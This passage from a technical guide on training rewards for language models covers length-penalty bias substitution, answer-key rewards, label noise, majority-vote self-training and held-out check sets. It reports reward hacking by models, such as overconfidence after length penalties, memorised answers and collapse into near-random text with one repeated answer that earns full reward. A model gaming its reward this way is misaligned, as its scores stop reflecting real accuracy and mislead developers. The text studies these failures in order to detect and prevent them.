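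The GSM8K column shows why a developer needs a control with no report. The bare instruction to revise made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong, probably because a finished calculation leaves the model nothing new to check and the instruction implies that something is wrong. The uninformed judge would have looked helpful if compared only with that control.

### When one bias replaces another

A developer who notices that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on this reward:

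reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

They trained four models at each of three penalties, λ = 0, 4 and 8. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the models' average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while their accuracy on trivia questions from TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Their confidence also predicted less well whether they were right, and its AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty left confidence, accuracy and AUROC unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes.

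Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models tend to score them lower, as the hedging tests in an earlier section showed. A length penalty adds another incentive to drop them. Shorter answers may also leave less room to reason towards a correct one, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU didn't change, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have considered the repair a success.

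Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published repairs on five reward models by having each model pick the best of several answers. One repair cut the average correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now gave higher scores to shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original. The other repair, Fein and colleagues' removal of a direction from the activations, still improved results for four of the five models.

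A test on a fixed set of answers can't rule out such a swap. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a repair with the same test scores can succeed, overcorrect or shift the bias to another feature, depending on which language model the developer then trains. None of the 30 published works on such repairs that they surveyed reported enough to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend testing the repaired reward with a short training run or best-of-several selection on at least two language models from different families, and measuring correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user before and after.

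### Rewards from an answer key

Training on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check that has a settled result, such as a comparison with an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give the usual rule for a question with a key:

r = 1 if the final answer is correct, and r = 0 if it is not

The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its reward minus the average for that question. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. A long explanation or a confident tone earns no reward by itself. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, whereas a lenient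 judge would have rewarded the most convincing error.

The rule also works outside mathematics. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Qwen3 model for correct answers to factual questions and raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 18.9% to 28.3%. Their method also taught the model to attempt an answer before reasoning about it, so the gain isn't due to the reward rule alone.

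The rule covers only the final answer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on eight mathematics problems. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model half its size, specialised in mathematics, took 302 steps. But the Llama model had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, a separate set of problems, and the Qwen model had gained 29.7. An LLM judge rated many of the Llama model's correct answers as unsupported by the reasoning before them. The model had apparently memorised the answers, and the reward didn't distinguish this from learning.

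The rule also encourages guessing over saying "I don't know", as right-or-wrong marking does in a benchmark. It can't score summaries or advice, which still need expert criteria or training guided by references.

### The pattern of errors in the reward

A wrong key or a faulty match puts errors into this reward too. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct keys with the model's most common wrong answer. Making up to 30% of the keys wrong did little harm in most settings. The Llama models got worse when 50% were wrong, while the Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% were wrong.

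Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step combines the results from hundreds of questions into one change to the model, so errors that push the model in different directions largely cancel, while errors that favour the same kind of answer add up. They compared the change that true labels would produce with the change from other rewards on the same answers. In the table, 1 means the two changes have the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite. The figures are estimates, so they can slightly exceed 1.

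| Reward | Labels that are wrong | Agreement with training on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Most common answer counts as correct | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| A general reward model | no labels | 0.98 |
| Length alone | no labels | −0.42 |

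Flipping by length marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. Two graders with the same accuracy can therefore have very different effects in training, and a grader that rewards presentation makes the more harmful kind of error. The harm isn't always large, though. On these mathematics problems, the reward model's bias barely changed the direction of a single training step.

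### Rewards from the model's own agreement

When there is no answer key, some developers use the model's own answers instead. Shafayat and colleagues had a mathematics model answer each question 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, this did about as well as training on true answers. On the third, with 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving with training on true answers. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earned the full reward because the answers always agreed.

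More votes can't prevent this. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model chooses the right one 40% of the time. The majority of three answers is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, extra samples make the vote more stable but don't correct a wrong majority. Training then makes the wrong answer even more common. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

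Wilson and colleagues explain that the method works at first because a wrong majority usually reflects a mistake specific to one question, and the other questions in the batch outweigh it. In their 20-step training run, accuracy on single answers to MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently. Wilson and colleagues expect the errors to accumulate when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly, and Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse after more than two passes through a smaller set.

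The results also depend heavily on the model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting helped only the models specialised in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 steps. They also tried rewarding self-certainty, a measure of how sure the model is of its own words. This reward counts confidence as success by design, and it led to collapse in every setting.

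A collapse can be hard to see in the text. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models that kept putting the same wrong answer in the final-answer box while the reasoning above it stayed mostly orderly. Their scores on other tasks hardly changed. Developers have tried filtering out uncertain votes and watching for correct answers that disappear from the vote. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

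### Keep a set of true answers out of training

The safeguard is a set of questions with verified answers that never enter the training data or the reward. At regular intervals, the developer has the current model answer these questions, runs the grader on its answers, and compares the grader's pass rate with the model's true accuracy. The table gives an invented example. The last column uses the earlier formula for a reported score and assumes the grader always passes 95% of correct answers.

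| Training step | Grader's pass rate | True accuracy | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 50% | 29% |
| 200 | 71% | 57% | 39% |
| 400 | 79% | 60% | 55% |
| 600 | 88% | 58% | 78% |
| 800 | 96% | 41% | 97% |

The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while true accuracy stays level or falls. Here that happens after step 400, so the developer should go back to the model saved at that point, even though the pass rate alone would suggest that step 800 is best. The false-positive rate has been rising since the start, but the model was still learning something useful until step 400. That rise alone is therefore a reason to check more often, but not yet a reason to stop.

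Real training runs show the same sign. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a Qwen model as it trained on majority votes. Agreement among its answers soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small labelled set was enough to choose a stopping point before the collapse. Rahman and colleagues describe a less dramatic case, in which the reward has levelled off and accuracy on other tests is flat. They advise against further training at that point because the model has probably learned all it can from that reward.

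With 500 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the developer can detect a collapse but not a decline of one or two points. Choosing the best of many saved models also favours lucky scores, so the developer needs a second set of questions, used only once, for the accuracy they publish. For tasks without an answer key, people have to label a sample of the trained model's answers, with enough time to use the sources. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes with the passage, which was too little.
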